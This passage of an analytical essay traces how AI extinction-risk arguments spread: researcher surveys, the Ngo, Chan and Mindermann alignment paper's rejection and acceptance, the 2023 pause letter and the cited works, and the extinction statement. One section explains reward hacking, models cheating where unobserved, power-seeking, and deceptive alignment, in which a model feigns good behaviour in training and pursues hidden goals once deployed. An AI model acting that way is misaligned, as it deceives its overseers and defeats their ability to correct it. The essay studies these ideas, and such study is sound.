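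Sundin also complains, more fairly, that campaigners quoted the survey selectively. It had two extinction questions, and they quoted the one with the higher median. They also left out the respondents' optimistic answers. On the question that covered both good and bad effects, 110 of the 559 respondents gave an extremely good outcome at least an even chance, while 50 gave an extremely bad outcome at least an even chance.

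If worried researchers are more likely to take part, every round would overstate the danger. AI Impacts says its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It also found that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as all respondents. That makes it hard to attribute the overall median to a worried subgroup. Grace still concedes that this bias is difficult to eliminate, and it may have grown, since the response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024.

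In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics of the 2023 round objected to its wording and its funding from effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's existence. Grace, who is not a neutral judge because her team ran the survey, answered that money for such surveys is easy to find, so the team has little reason to please funders, and that it spends much of its funding on paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

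The objection about wording has better support, some of it from the survey team. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when they were first shown the odds of other unlikely events. Grace doubts that AI researchers would react so strongly, since someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Her argument is reasonable, but she could test it by including such examples in the next survey.

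She also accepts that respondents may have been thinking of disempowerment or other disasters rather than extinction. Harris and Tegmark mentioned only extinction, so they claimed more than the survey showed. Harari's essay kept the wider wording.

### A widely discussed paper in 2017

AI Impacts says that the survey's first paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, so the survey did not need ChatGPT to attract attention. Nothing comparable to ChatGPT had happened by then. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol more than a year earlier, although it did beat another leading player, Ke Jie, in the month the paper appeared.

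*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported in its abstract that researchers expected AI to outperform humans at translating languages by 2024, driving a truck by 2027 and working as a surgeon by 2053. Dated predictions like these can interest journalists in any year. The abstract did not mention the researchers' median estimate of a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

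Specialists knew about that result before ChatGPT. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on extinction risk, quoted it alongside the finding that about half of respondents wanted more work on safety.

The January 2024 paper is a useful comparison because it came from the same project, had the same format and reported the same 5% median. Again, no new shock occurred that month. This time the abstract covered extinction as well as dates, and the press picked out the extinction result. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, is typical, but its article understated the survey's result. It gave 5% as the chance that AI would become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity, when the median on the question about losing control of AI was 10%. IFLScience also understated the result by calling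 5% the mean, which was 16.2% on the general question.

Timing therefore seems to have affected which of the survey's findings people repeated more than it affected whether they noticed the survey. But the researchers added direct questions about extinction after 2016 and mentioned it in the 2024 abstract. The 2017 ranking also came from AI Impacts and doesn't show which results people were discussing.

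### Old answers in the debates of 2026

The fourth round came out in September 2026, when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the argument over human extinction as having reached the general public. Respondents had answered the survey 21 months earlier, before DeepSeek's R1, Anthropic's Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face.

AI Impacts does not seem to have been waiting for a suitable moment to publish. In July 2025 a forum user asked for newer surveys in AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the results should be out soon. She was still promising them in October. Long delays are not unusual in this field. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a related survey, collected its answers in late 2019 and was published in June 2022.

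Journalists used the old answers to put new warnings in context. Portfolio argued that the wave of alarming news was based on years of measurable uncertainty among experts rather than media panic. Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* set the survey beside interviews with twelve current and former laboratory employees because the survey offered a broader sample. The survey team, however, thought its sample probably included too few researchers from frontier AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which the team draws names.

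The age of the data helped Portfolio's argument. Across the three extinction questions, 51% of 1,489 respondents in December 2024 gave a probability of at least 10%, and the 2026 incidents cannot explain that result. The claim that had rested on 81 people in 2023 now had much firmer support, provided that it included severe disempowerment as well as extinction. But the data could not show what researchers thought after the incidents.

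There was little newer evidence. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It found that 9.7% expected AI to have an extremely negative long-term impact on humanity, and 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Cybernews's questions differ too much from AI Impacts' for the figures to show a trend.

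*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 3,220 valid answers from AI models that were asked the general question from 2023, word for word, in November. The 10% figure matches the median from the human respondents of December 2024, but this is weak confirmation because the models may have learned the figure from coverage of the survey.

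## A paper on misalignment rejected in 2023 and accepted in 2024

On 11 August 2022 Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, posted a long argument titled *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already worried about AI. He meant it for people who knew machine learning but not the debate about risk. It used the terms of deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT, to restate older arguments about misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with what people want.

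A preprint followed on 30 August, with revisions in December 2022 and February 2023. Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann joined Ngo as co-authors of later versions. ICML rejected the paper in the spring of 2023. The authors posted another revision on 1 September, and ICLR then accepted the paper and published it as Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2024). The central argument stayed the same, so the two decisions are close to a matched comparison, but the conference, the reviewers and some of the paper's evidence also changed.

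### From reward hacking to power-seeking

Ngo and his co-authors assume that a company builds AGI much as companies built the chatbots of 2023. The company trains a large neural network on huge amounts of data, then fine-tunes it through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's behaviour and training reinforces whatever earns high ratings.

The argument begins with reward hacking, where a model earns high ratings without doing what its developers want. In one experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. It learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the human raters. Careful supervisors can catch tricks like this, but it becomes harder once a model has "situational awareness", the ability to apply knowledge about itself and its circumstances when choosing what to do. Such a model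 could behave well most of the time and cheat only where it predicts nobody will notice. Punishing the cheating that supervisors catch may then teach it to cheat more subtly.

The second step concerns goals. A model has a goal, in the authors' sense, if it represents possible outcomes internally, predicts which plans would lead to them, and consistently chooses plans it expects to produce the outcomes it favours. Training can give a model a goal that works well in training but badly elsewhere. In a toy game that rewarded opening boxes, keys were scarce during training, so the program learned to collect keys. When researchers gave it plenty of keys and few boxes, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

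The authors give three reasons why training might reinforce a misaligned goal:

- Raters may make the same mistake repeatedly, which rewards being convincing over being truthful.
- A model may come to pursue the reward signal itself.
- A goal such as acquiring resources may help with so many tasks that training keeps reinforcing it.

They also expect capable models to learn goals that apply far beyond their training. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions in English, and it followed them in French too.

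The last step is power-seeking. Money, influence and survival help with almost any goal. Nick Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence, and Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized it in 2021. They defined the power of a situation as its average value across many possible reward functions, and proved that the best strategies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to lead to high-power situations.

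Training might fail to remove a power-seeking goal because of what the authors call deceptive alignment. If a model has the wrong goal and plans only its next action, it acts on that goal during training, earns a low reward, and is corrected. A model with the wrong goal that plans further ahead may do what its trainers want throughout training, because high reward protects its goal from change and makes people more likely to deploy it. After deployment, it can act on the goal it had all along.

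The step to broad goals is the most disputed. In *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, a friendly but critical essay on the Substack The Violet Hour, a blogger accepts that models hack rewards and have goals of a sort, but doubts that those goals will be ambitious enough to threaten civilisation. A good father wants some money for his children without wanting unlimited money, and an AI that runs a supermarket chain might likewise plan shrewdly for profit without ever trying to take over anything. Ngo and his co-authors point out that developers may train models directly on ambitious tasks such as running organisations. The blogger replies that this could lead to great economic change without catastrophe, and no experiment available in 2023 could settle the disagreement.

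### ICML's objection

Ngo announced the rejection on Twitter on 28 April 2023. The tweet is quoted in *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, a thread on a Reddit forum that mocks the community where many of these arguments developed. According to the quoted tweet, ICML allowed position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results, but it found the authors' main concerns too "speculative" and the paper "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work".

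The Violet Hour's essay supports the hostile thread on the main point. It adds that the reviewers liked the paper and that the chair vetoed it as "too speculative". Both accounts probably come from Ngo, so they give only the authors' side.

The chair's language closely resembles the conference rules. For 2023, ICML asked for "novel results" and said it would judge them on how far they were "objectively established" and/or on their potential impact. A strict reading of these rules counted against the paper, since even the published version describes its main contribution as conceptual analysis of existing findings. But "and/or" allowed the chair to accept it for its potential impact, especially if the reviewers were in favour.

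Lack of public attention is a poor explanation for the veto. The paper was under review when GPT-4 came out and when the pause letter, which cited an earlier version of the paper, made headlines around the world. By the time ICLR announced its decisions in January 2024, Google searches for existential risk had fallen back. If public attention had been decisive, the earlier submission should have had the better chance.

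The rejection does not seem to have hurt the paper's standing among specialists. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, recommended it on Twitter in December 2022 and again ten days after Ngo's announcement, in posts collected by upcarta.

### Did researchers change their minds?

A slower change of opinion within the field might still explain the acceptance. On 20 December 2023, *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* (Wagstaff, 2023) announced a separate track for position papers, which ICML expected to accept about the same share of submissions as the main track. Reviewers were to judge whether a paper offered a compelling perspective that deserved wider exposure, even if they disagreed with it. Under those rules, a chair would have found it harder to reject Ngo's paper for lacking technical results.

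The track's deadline was 1 February 2024, after ICLR's decision, so it came too late to help this paper. The track is also weak evidence that the field had become more worried about AI. ICML explained in the full call for papers that many important contributions to a fast-broadening field did not fit the format of a conventional research paper. Only one of the ten example topics mentioned the concerns of people working on AGI safety, and it also mentioned AI ethics. NeurIPS has since adopted the format and says its 2026 position-paper track received 969 submissions.

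Answers to the AI Impacts survey stayed steady, which suggests that researchers did not change their minds about the danger. They may have become more willing to publish work on it without becoming more worried, which would fit the rapid growth in safety papers. But if the ICML reviewers already liked the paper, it could have been accepted at ICLR even if the reviewers there were no more open-minded than those at ICML.

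### A more cautious text with new evidence

The authors toned down some of their claims. In the forum post, Ngo wrote that, without substantial action, AGIs "will likely" pursue goals that people would find very undesirable. By the September 2023 version, Ngo and colleagues wrote only that AGIs "could learn to" pursue goals in conflict with human interests. They may have made that change before submitting the paper to ICML.

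Other changes make the paper look more technical. The earlier abstract had a sentence, ridiculed in the Reddit thread, about how misaligned AGIs might "irreversibly undermine human control over the world". The ICLR abstract leaves it out, calls the work a position paper, and says that it examines a "technical difficulty". An appendix to the published version discusses how AI systems might gain control. The authors put almost the same sentence back into the abstract of their 2025 revision, so they probably left it out of the ICLR version more because of the venue than because their views had changed.

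In the ICLR version, Ngo and colleagues also openly defend speculation. They argue that researchers cannot yet verify how neural networks will behave, that new abilities can appear with little warning, and that a formal theory could come too late to prevent harm.

The revised paper also included new experiments. GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about its own architecture and training. Earlier tests of this kind on other models had been inconclusive. GPT-4 was also right every time it was asked whether a particular news article could have been in its training data. This second test matters to the paper's argument because a deceptive model would have to recognise when training was over. GPT-4 came out after ICML's January deadline, so the original submission cannot have included either result.

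These tests are the kind of technical work the ICML chair had asked for, but there isn't much of it. It is far easier for a model to recognise that a news story is too recent to have been in its training data than to work out that training has ended and change its behaviour accordingly. The paper notes that the tests covered only whether GPT-4 could spot text that did not fit its original training data.

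Other researchers supplied more evidence. For example, Alexander Pan and colleagues found in 2023 that language models fine-tuned to score highly in text-based games took the most power-seeking actions. The published version also cites a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which appeared too late for the reviewers to rely on. The 2025 revision adds more direct experimental evidence, but that played no part in the acceptance.

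The authors give several reasons for the disputed step to broad goals, then say that they will "assume" it from there on. A reader who found the argument too speculative in April 2023 could have made the same complaint about the version ICLR published. The new evidence probably made the paper easier to accept, but it did not answer the chair's main objection.

### How often a second committee disagrees

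In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two committees that worked independently, to measure how much its decisions depend on who judges a paper. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) gives the detailed results of the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2023) compares the two.

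| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers judged by both committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Share of rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Acceptance depends partly, but not entirely, on chance. In 2014 the two committees agreed on accepting 22 papers and rejecting 101. If they had picked at random at the same acceptance rates, they would have agreed on accepting only about 11. But about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by the other committee. The results were much the same in 2021, when the conference was five times bigger, so its growth does not seem to have made decisions more arbitrary.

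The last row of the table shows that a different committee would have accepted roughly one in six rejected papers unchanged. Ngo's paper probably had better odds, because its reviewers reportedly liked it and a single chair blocked it. Rejection was also the usual outcome, since ICML accepted only 27.9% of submissions in 2023, according to figures posted in *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*.

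The NeurIPS figures do not apply exactly to this case, because both committees in each experiment followed the same conference's rules, whereas Ngo's paper went to a different conference. ICLR also published position papers, and its chairs may have been more willing to accept conceptual work. Selection is also a problem, because the paper attracts interest for its differing results, and a second committee would be expected to accept about 15 of every 100 rejected papers.

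A different chair and a better-supported text are together enough to explain the acceptance, and neither depends on a shift in public attention. Which of the two mattered more is harder to judge, because the authors revised the paper after ICML rejected it and before submitting it to ICLR.

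## The pause letter of March 2023 and the older works it cited

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) cited a preprint of Ngo's paper in its first footnote while ICML was still reviewing the paper. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, while work on existing systems continued. The letter did not define "more powerful", but the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested a limit on the computing used in a training run.

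The letter is dated 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release, but most people saw it about a week later. DAIR (2023), a research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, says it was published on 28 March. Kahn (2023) covered it the next morning in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Harari's essay appeared in the *New York Times* on 24 March, so its readers probably read his aeroplane comparison before they heard of the letter.

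The institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Musk, Harari and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, along with a few researchers from DeepMind, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Somebody shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to check names, and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* noted that the false signatures included one in the name of China's president, Xi Jinping. The institute counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May, and the total later reached 31,810.

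### Twelve works in one footnote

The institute opened the letter by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". The footnote to that phrase lists twelve works.

| First public | Work | Main subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | Bostrom, "Superintelligence" | Losing control of machines smarter than people |
| 2017 | Tegmark, "Life 3.0" | Possible futures with advanced AI |
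| 2019 | Russell, "Human Compatible" | Machines that pursue badly chosen objectives |
| 2020 | Christian, "The Alignment Problem" | Research on making AI do what people want |
| 2021 | Bender and others, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" | Present harms of large language models |
| 2021 | Weidinger and others, "Ethical and social risks of harm from language models" | A catalogue of such harms |
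| 2021 | Carlsmith, "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" | The case for worry, step by step |
| 2022 | Hendrycks and Mazeika, "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" | How research raises or lowers extinction risk |
| 2022 | Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, "Current and near-term AI as a potential existential risk factor" | How present AI could worsen other dangers |
| 2022 | Ngo, "The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective" | Misaligned goals in trained networks |
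| 2022 | Cohen and others, "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" | Systems that seize control of their own reward |
| 2023 | Eloundou and others, "GPTs are GPTs" | Jobs that language models could affect |

Eleven of the twelve works were available before ChatGPT. The exception, the study of jobs, came out days before the letter. Four of the other works were also fairly recent, having first appeared in 2022.

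The institute cited this literature as authority but left out its reasoning. The letter does not explain why a capable system might seek power, or how training could give it goals its developers never intended, although Bostrom, Russell, Carlsmith and Ngo had all written about these questions at length. The institute instead asked whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It based its case for acting at once on the race between laboratories and on OpenAI's remark that independent review might become important "at some point". Readers could agree with all of these points without knowing the older arguments.

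People who already knew the older books and papers were citing them to a much bigger audience, so the footnote doesn't show that outsiders had gone back to them either. Tegmark was the institute's president, and Russell advised on the draft. Both signed the letter, as did Michael Osborne and Zachary Kenton, who had each co-written one of the cited papers.

"Stochastic Parrots" probably got the most press attention of the cited works, because its authors rejected the letter. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, four experts objected to the use of their work. Emily Bender, Gebru and their two co-authors responded that people should worry about the exploitative practices of AI companies, not imaginary "powerful digital minds". Tegmark told Reuters that a citation meant only that the institute thought the author endorsed that one sentence, according to Fox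 Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

The citation is doubtful even by that standard. The sentence is about systems with human-competitive intelligence, but Bender told her Twitter followers that the harms had never been about AI being too powerful. The four authors also said that they had proposed some of the letter's recommendations in 2021, such as systems for marking synthetic media. If the institute did take that idea from them, it cited their paper for a claim they rejected instead of the proposal they wanted credit for. But many people were proposing watermarks by 2023, and the idea could have come from any of them.

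### "Superintelligence" and the wave of 2014

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, published "Superintelligence" in July 2014. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could control the future, that great intelligence does not guarantee humane goals, and that people might have only one chance to get the machine's goals right. The book was on the *New York Times* list of bestselling science books that August.

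Famous readers helped draw attention to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Hawking's warning followed in December, Bill Gates said in January 2015 that he shared the concern, and the *New Yorker* ran a long profile of Bostrom that November. No new AI product had impressed the public in the way ChatGPT later would. The wave of 2014 therefore shows that warnings about AI can get a hearing without a technical breakthrough, although it led to headlines and research grants rather than laws.

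It is much less clear whether readers returned to Bostrom's book in 2023, and a footnote is weak evidence that they did. To count as rediscovered, the book would have needed its citations to grow faster than safety research, which was itself growing rapidly. That would have been hard for a bestseller that already had thousands of citations. Journalists had less need to rediscover Bostrom because British newspapers had been quoting him for years.

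Among specialists, newer works had partly replaced the book. Carlsmith presented the worry as an argument that readers could check premise by premise, and Ngo restated it for people who train neural networks. The book may therefore have been overtaken, but only its yearly share of citations could confirm that.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the research on AI safety. He circulated it in April 2021 and posted it as a preprint in June 2022. It divides the case for worry into six claims about the period up to 2070, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

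1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand what having power over people would allow them to do (65%).
2. People will have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build such systems without a tendency to seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that have it but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
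4. Some of the deployed systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).
5. This will grow until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six gives the overall estimate:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The third claim is especially important. Companies have good commercial reasons to fix a system that visibly misbehaves, but they may have less reason to fix one that only looks well behaved, because it might sell just as well as a safe one.

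The method can be criticised for producing estimates that are too low or too high. People seldom give any step a probability close to 100%, so a long chain tends to produce a small number whatever the subject. But each premise may also sound likelier than it should, because the report has just described a vivid way for it to come true. Reviewers whom Open Philanthropy recruited in 2021 gave overall estimates ranging from far below 1% to well over 50%. Carlsmith's own estimate had moved to more than 10% by May 2022, six months before ChatGPT.

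The citation record provides little evidence about ChatGPT's effect here. The preprint had been out for only five months when the chatbot was released, so there is hardly any earlier data to compare with, and citations to a new paper usually rise for a few years anyway.

Ngo drew on the report in 2022. OpenAI cited it in March 2023, in its account of GPT-4's risks, to explain why power-seeking was worth testing for. The pause letter came out days later, so it did not prompt that citation. Later that year professional forecasters estimated the probability of each of the report's premises, and in 2025 a shorter version appeared in an Oxford University Press collection. The report's readership seems to have kept widening beyond the specialists who knew it before the shock.

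### Slowing down, three months earlier

Carlsmith's report was about whether to worry about AI risk. The demand for a pause had much less support in the older literature, as Katja Grace's essay "Let's think about slowing down AI" shows. Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, published it on 22 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release.

Grace was writing for people who already feared AI. Many of them hoped to prevent disaster by working out how to build safe systems in time, and thought that trying to slow everyone else down was hopeless or slightly disreputable. She replied that societies quite often hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning. She also questioned the comparison with an arms race, because there is little point in winning if the technology may kill the winner. She had to argue this at length, which suggests that slowing AI was still a minority position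 among the people most alarmed by it.

By the following May she was arguing against the arms-race comparison in *Time*. The central idea was the same as in her earlier forum essay, but she was now writing for a mass readership, and GPT-4 and the pause letter had come out in between. The two pieces also differ in length and style, so they are a loose match.

The institute did not cite Grace's essay. The letter and the essay both use human cloning as a precedent, and both Grace and the institute's FAQs mention the limits that biologists placed on recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. But these are standard examples of scientific restraint, so the overlap is too general to show that the institute took ideas from the essay.

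### Why people signed

In *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. They emailed 143 people, mostly from the first hundred signatories with public addresses, plus nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. It was a course paper without peer review, and they acknowledge that their sample was very small and biased.

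Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter but valued it as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Others wanted to alert regulators or the public, or to give companies an excuse for caution that would otherwise put them at a disadvantage to rivals. All of them thought AI development was moving too fast, but mostly because they worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. Only a few shared the letter's concern with human survival.

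Most of the interviews took place between 20 April and 8 May, when it was already clear that no pause was coming, so some people may have remembered their hopes as lower than they had been. The tens of thousands who signed later may also have had different motives from these early signatories, who were mostly academics. Still, if the sample is roughly typical, signing the letter does not show agreement with Bostrom or Carlsmith. The letter was short and listed many dangers, so it attracted people who would have disagreed about most of the works in its footnote.

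### No laboratory paused

When Kahn asked for a response, Anthropic's spokesperson said it was helpful that people were debating approaches to safety and pointed him to an earlier company blog post on the subject. Musk said in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to the pause (Mollman 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*), and the next month he announced his own AI company. In *The Pause Letter*, the institute's review after one year, Aguirre (2024) conceded that the companies had, if anything, sped up.

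Tegmark nevertheless considered the letter a success. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing one without being called Luddites. He pointed to Senate hearings and to politicians now asking about the subject. Osborne likewise told Analytics India Magazine that political discussion of AI's harms had become acceptable.

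That is a more modest aim than the institute gave at the time. In its FAQs of 31 March 2023, the "central hope" was that the racing companies would pause and coordinate. The institute added on the same page that the proposal could help build political will, an aim Tegmark gave more prominence after the first had failed. It is also hard to tell how much the letter changed politics, because GPT-4 and the extinction statement came out in the same three months. Aguirre's list of regulatory progress includes the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021.

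Tegmark's explanation of why people listened is more useful for separating the effect of timing from that of content. He recalled Alan Turing's 1951 warning that people should expect to lose control to machines that outsmarted them. He said nobody had convincingly refuted it, but people had ignored it because they thought they had decades to solve the problem. On that view, the argument was already available and GPT-4 made it urgent. Tegmark had campaigned on the issue for years, so he would naturally think the old argument sound. But his account fits the AI Impacts surveys, in which researchers brought forward their predicted dates for human-level AI between 2022 and 2023 while their estimates of extinction risk hardly changed.

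Critics thought even the attention the letter drew did harm. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote on Twitter that the letter fed the hype about AI, made existing harms harder to tackle, and would probably benefit the companies it was meant to restrain. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He thought AI was already helping people in education and health care, and that only governments could enforce a halt, which would mean officials stopping a technology they did not understand.

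Ng's point about enforcement held up best. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and co-wrote one of the twelve cited works, reached much the same view from the opposite side of the debate. He told Analytics India Magazine that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they thought it careless about safety, and that two years later they were doing the same thing as OpenAI. He concluded that companies would not pause voluntarily and that society should develop the means to make them pause.

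### Three letters from one institute

The Future of Life Institute also organised letters in the same format in January 2015 and October 2025, and its demands grew with each one.

| | January 2015 | March 2023 | October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand | More research on making AI safe and beneficial | A pause of at least six months above GPT-4's level | A ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
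| Signatures | 11,251 | 31,810 | 71,390 or 134,015 |
| Coverage | International, led by Hawking and Musk | Explosive, with weeks of argument | Worldwide, led by celebrities and politicians |
| Result | Research grants | No pause; more political debate | No ban |

The first two totals come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters*. The institute's pages give different figures for the third. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* shows the lower figure, which includes 5,000 names from another group's petition, and the institute's main website shows the higher one.

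On either count, the most radical demand attracted the most signatures, and it attracted them quickly. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 names on the first day, and the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* put the total at almost 65,000 around the end of that month. The pause letter had fewer than half as many after six weeks. But the 2025 statement was a single sentence, and its supporters ranged from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser. It could therefore reach people who would not have read a letter about training runs.

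Neither of the other two letters followed a technical shock. The 2015 letter built on interest raised by Bostrom's book and Hawking's warning, and the 2025 statement came between the DeepSeek sell-off and the alarm over Mythos. All three still made international news, which suggests that famous names and a simple demand can win coverage without a technical shock.

The 2023 letter was also remembered for longer, and here its timing probably did matter. Senators were holding hearings within weeks, while millions of people were trying the technology for themselves. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduced a podcast episode in March 2026 by recalling the 2023 letter and remarking that everybody had since moved on, although the statement of October 2025 was only five months old. One podcast is a small sample of public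 opinion, but its producers' choice of a three-year-old example suggests that the letter was still the better remembered of the two.

The results match what each appeal asked for more closely than they match its timing. In 2015 the institute asked for research, which Musk, a rich signatory, could pay for himself. He gave $10 million within days, and by July the institute had awarded grants to 37 projects. He had also attended the conference that led to the letter, so he might have given the money without the letter. The 2023 letter could succeed only if several competing companies stopped at once, and the 2025 statement can succeed only if governments forbid something that those companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build. None of the three appeals started inside the laboratories, unlike an employees' letter in 2026.

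## The extinction-risk statement of May 2023 and the scientists who changed their minds

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word warning. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". The warning got attention even though it did not explain how AI could kill everyone, cite any research or propose a policy.

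### How the center gathered the names

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, explained to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, why the statement was so short. He wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the exact dangers or remedies, and thought a list of 30 interventions would dilute the message. The center first showed the sentence to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month. The statement then reached the major laboratories, where some employees signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff confirmed every signature by email or personal contact, which avoided the false names that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute in March.

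More than 350 people had signed the statement by the first day. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter, and more than 100 professors of AI. No leader from Meta signed.

Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their fears only in private, but at least one of them, Sam Altman, had already done so in public. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, a stronger claim than the one he signed in 2023. Altman then ran a firm that invested in start-ups, and his post drew far less attention than the statement. By 2023 his opinion had changed little, but it mattered far more to journalists and governments because he ran the company behind ChatGPT.

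### Front pages and speeches

Much of the coverage was sceptical. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Roose noted that researchers who predict such disruption sometimes do not explain how it would happen. A professor of AI made the same complaint in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk," we need to clarify how it could happen*. He knew and respected many of the signatories, but thought the statement's wording was bound to cause alarm and that its authors should say what they feared.

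In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety said that people found the most severe risks difficult to raise, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. This was a more limited aim than persuading sceptics, and a list of names could achieve it without an argument. Readers of *Statement on AI Extinction*, the forum post announcing the statement, reported that the most common objection elsewhere online was that the laboratories wanted regulation to keep out competitors. One reader replied that most signatories were academics, who had no such interest. Another thought professors might also prefer to focus on a distant catastrophe rather than on present harms they could do something about.

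Within five months, three leading officials had used the statement. *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'* (Massoud, 2023) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told journalists on 12 June that scientists had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. The signatories had made the weaker claim that extinction risk from AI should be a priority alongside nuclear war. But the center's own press release had already exaggerated that claim in its headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War".

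Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the full sentence aloud in September (von der Leyen (2023), in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, did the same in October but added that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over" and that some experts thought it would never happen (Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*).

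These officials attached the warning to different proposals. In his June briefing, transcribed as *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, Guterres favoured an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea OpenAI's leaders had put forward in May. He also insisted that new fears about AI must not distract from the damage digital platforms were already doing. Von der Leyen wanted a scientific panel like the one on climate change, and Sunak announced a British institute to test AI models. Because the signatories had not proposed any policy, politicians could quote them without committing to one.

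### Polls that used the sentence

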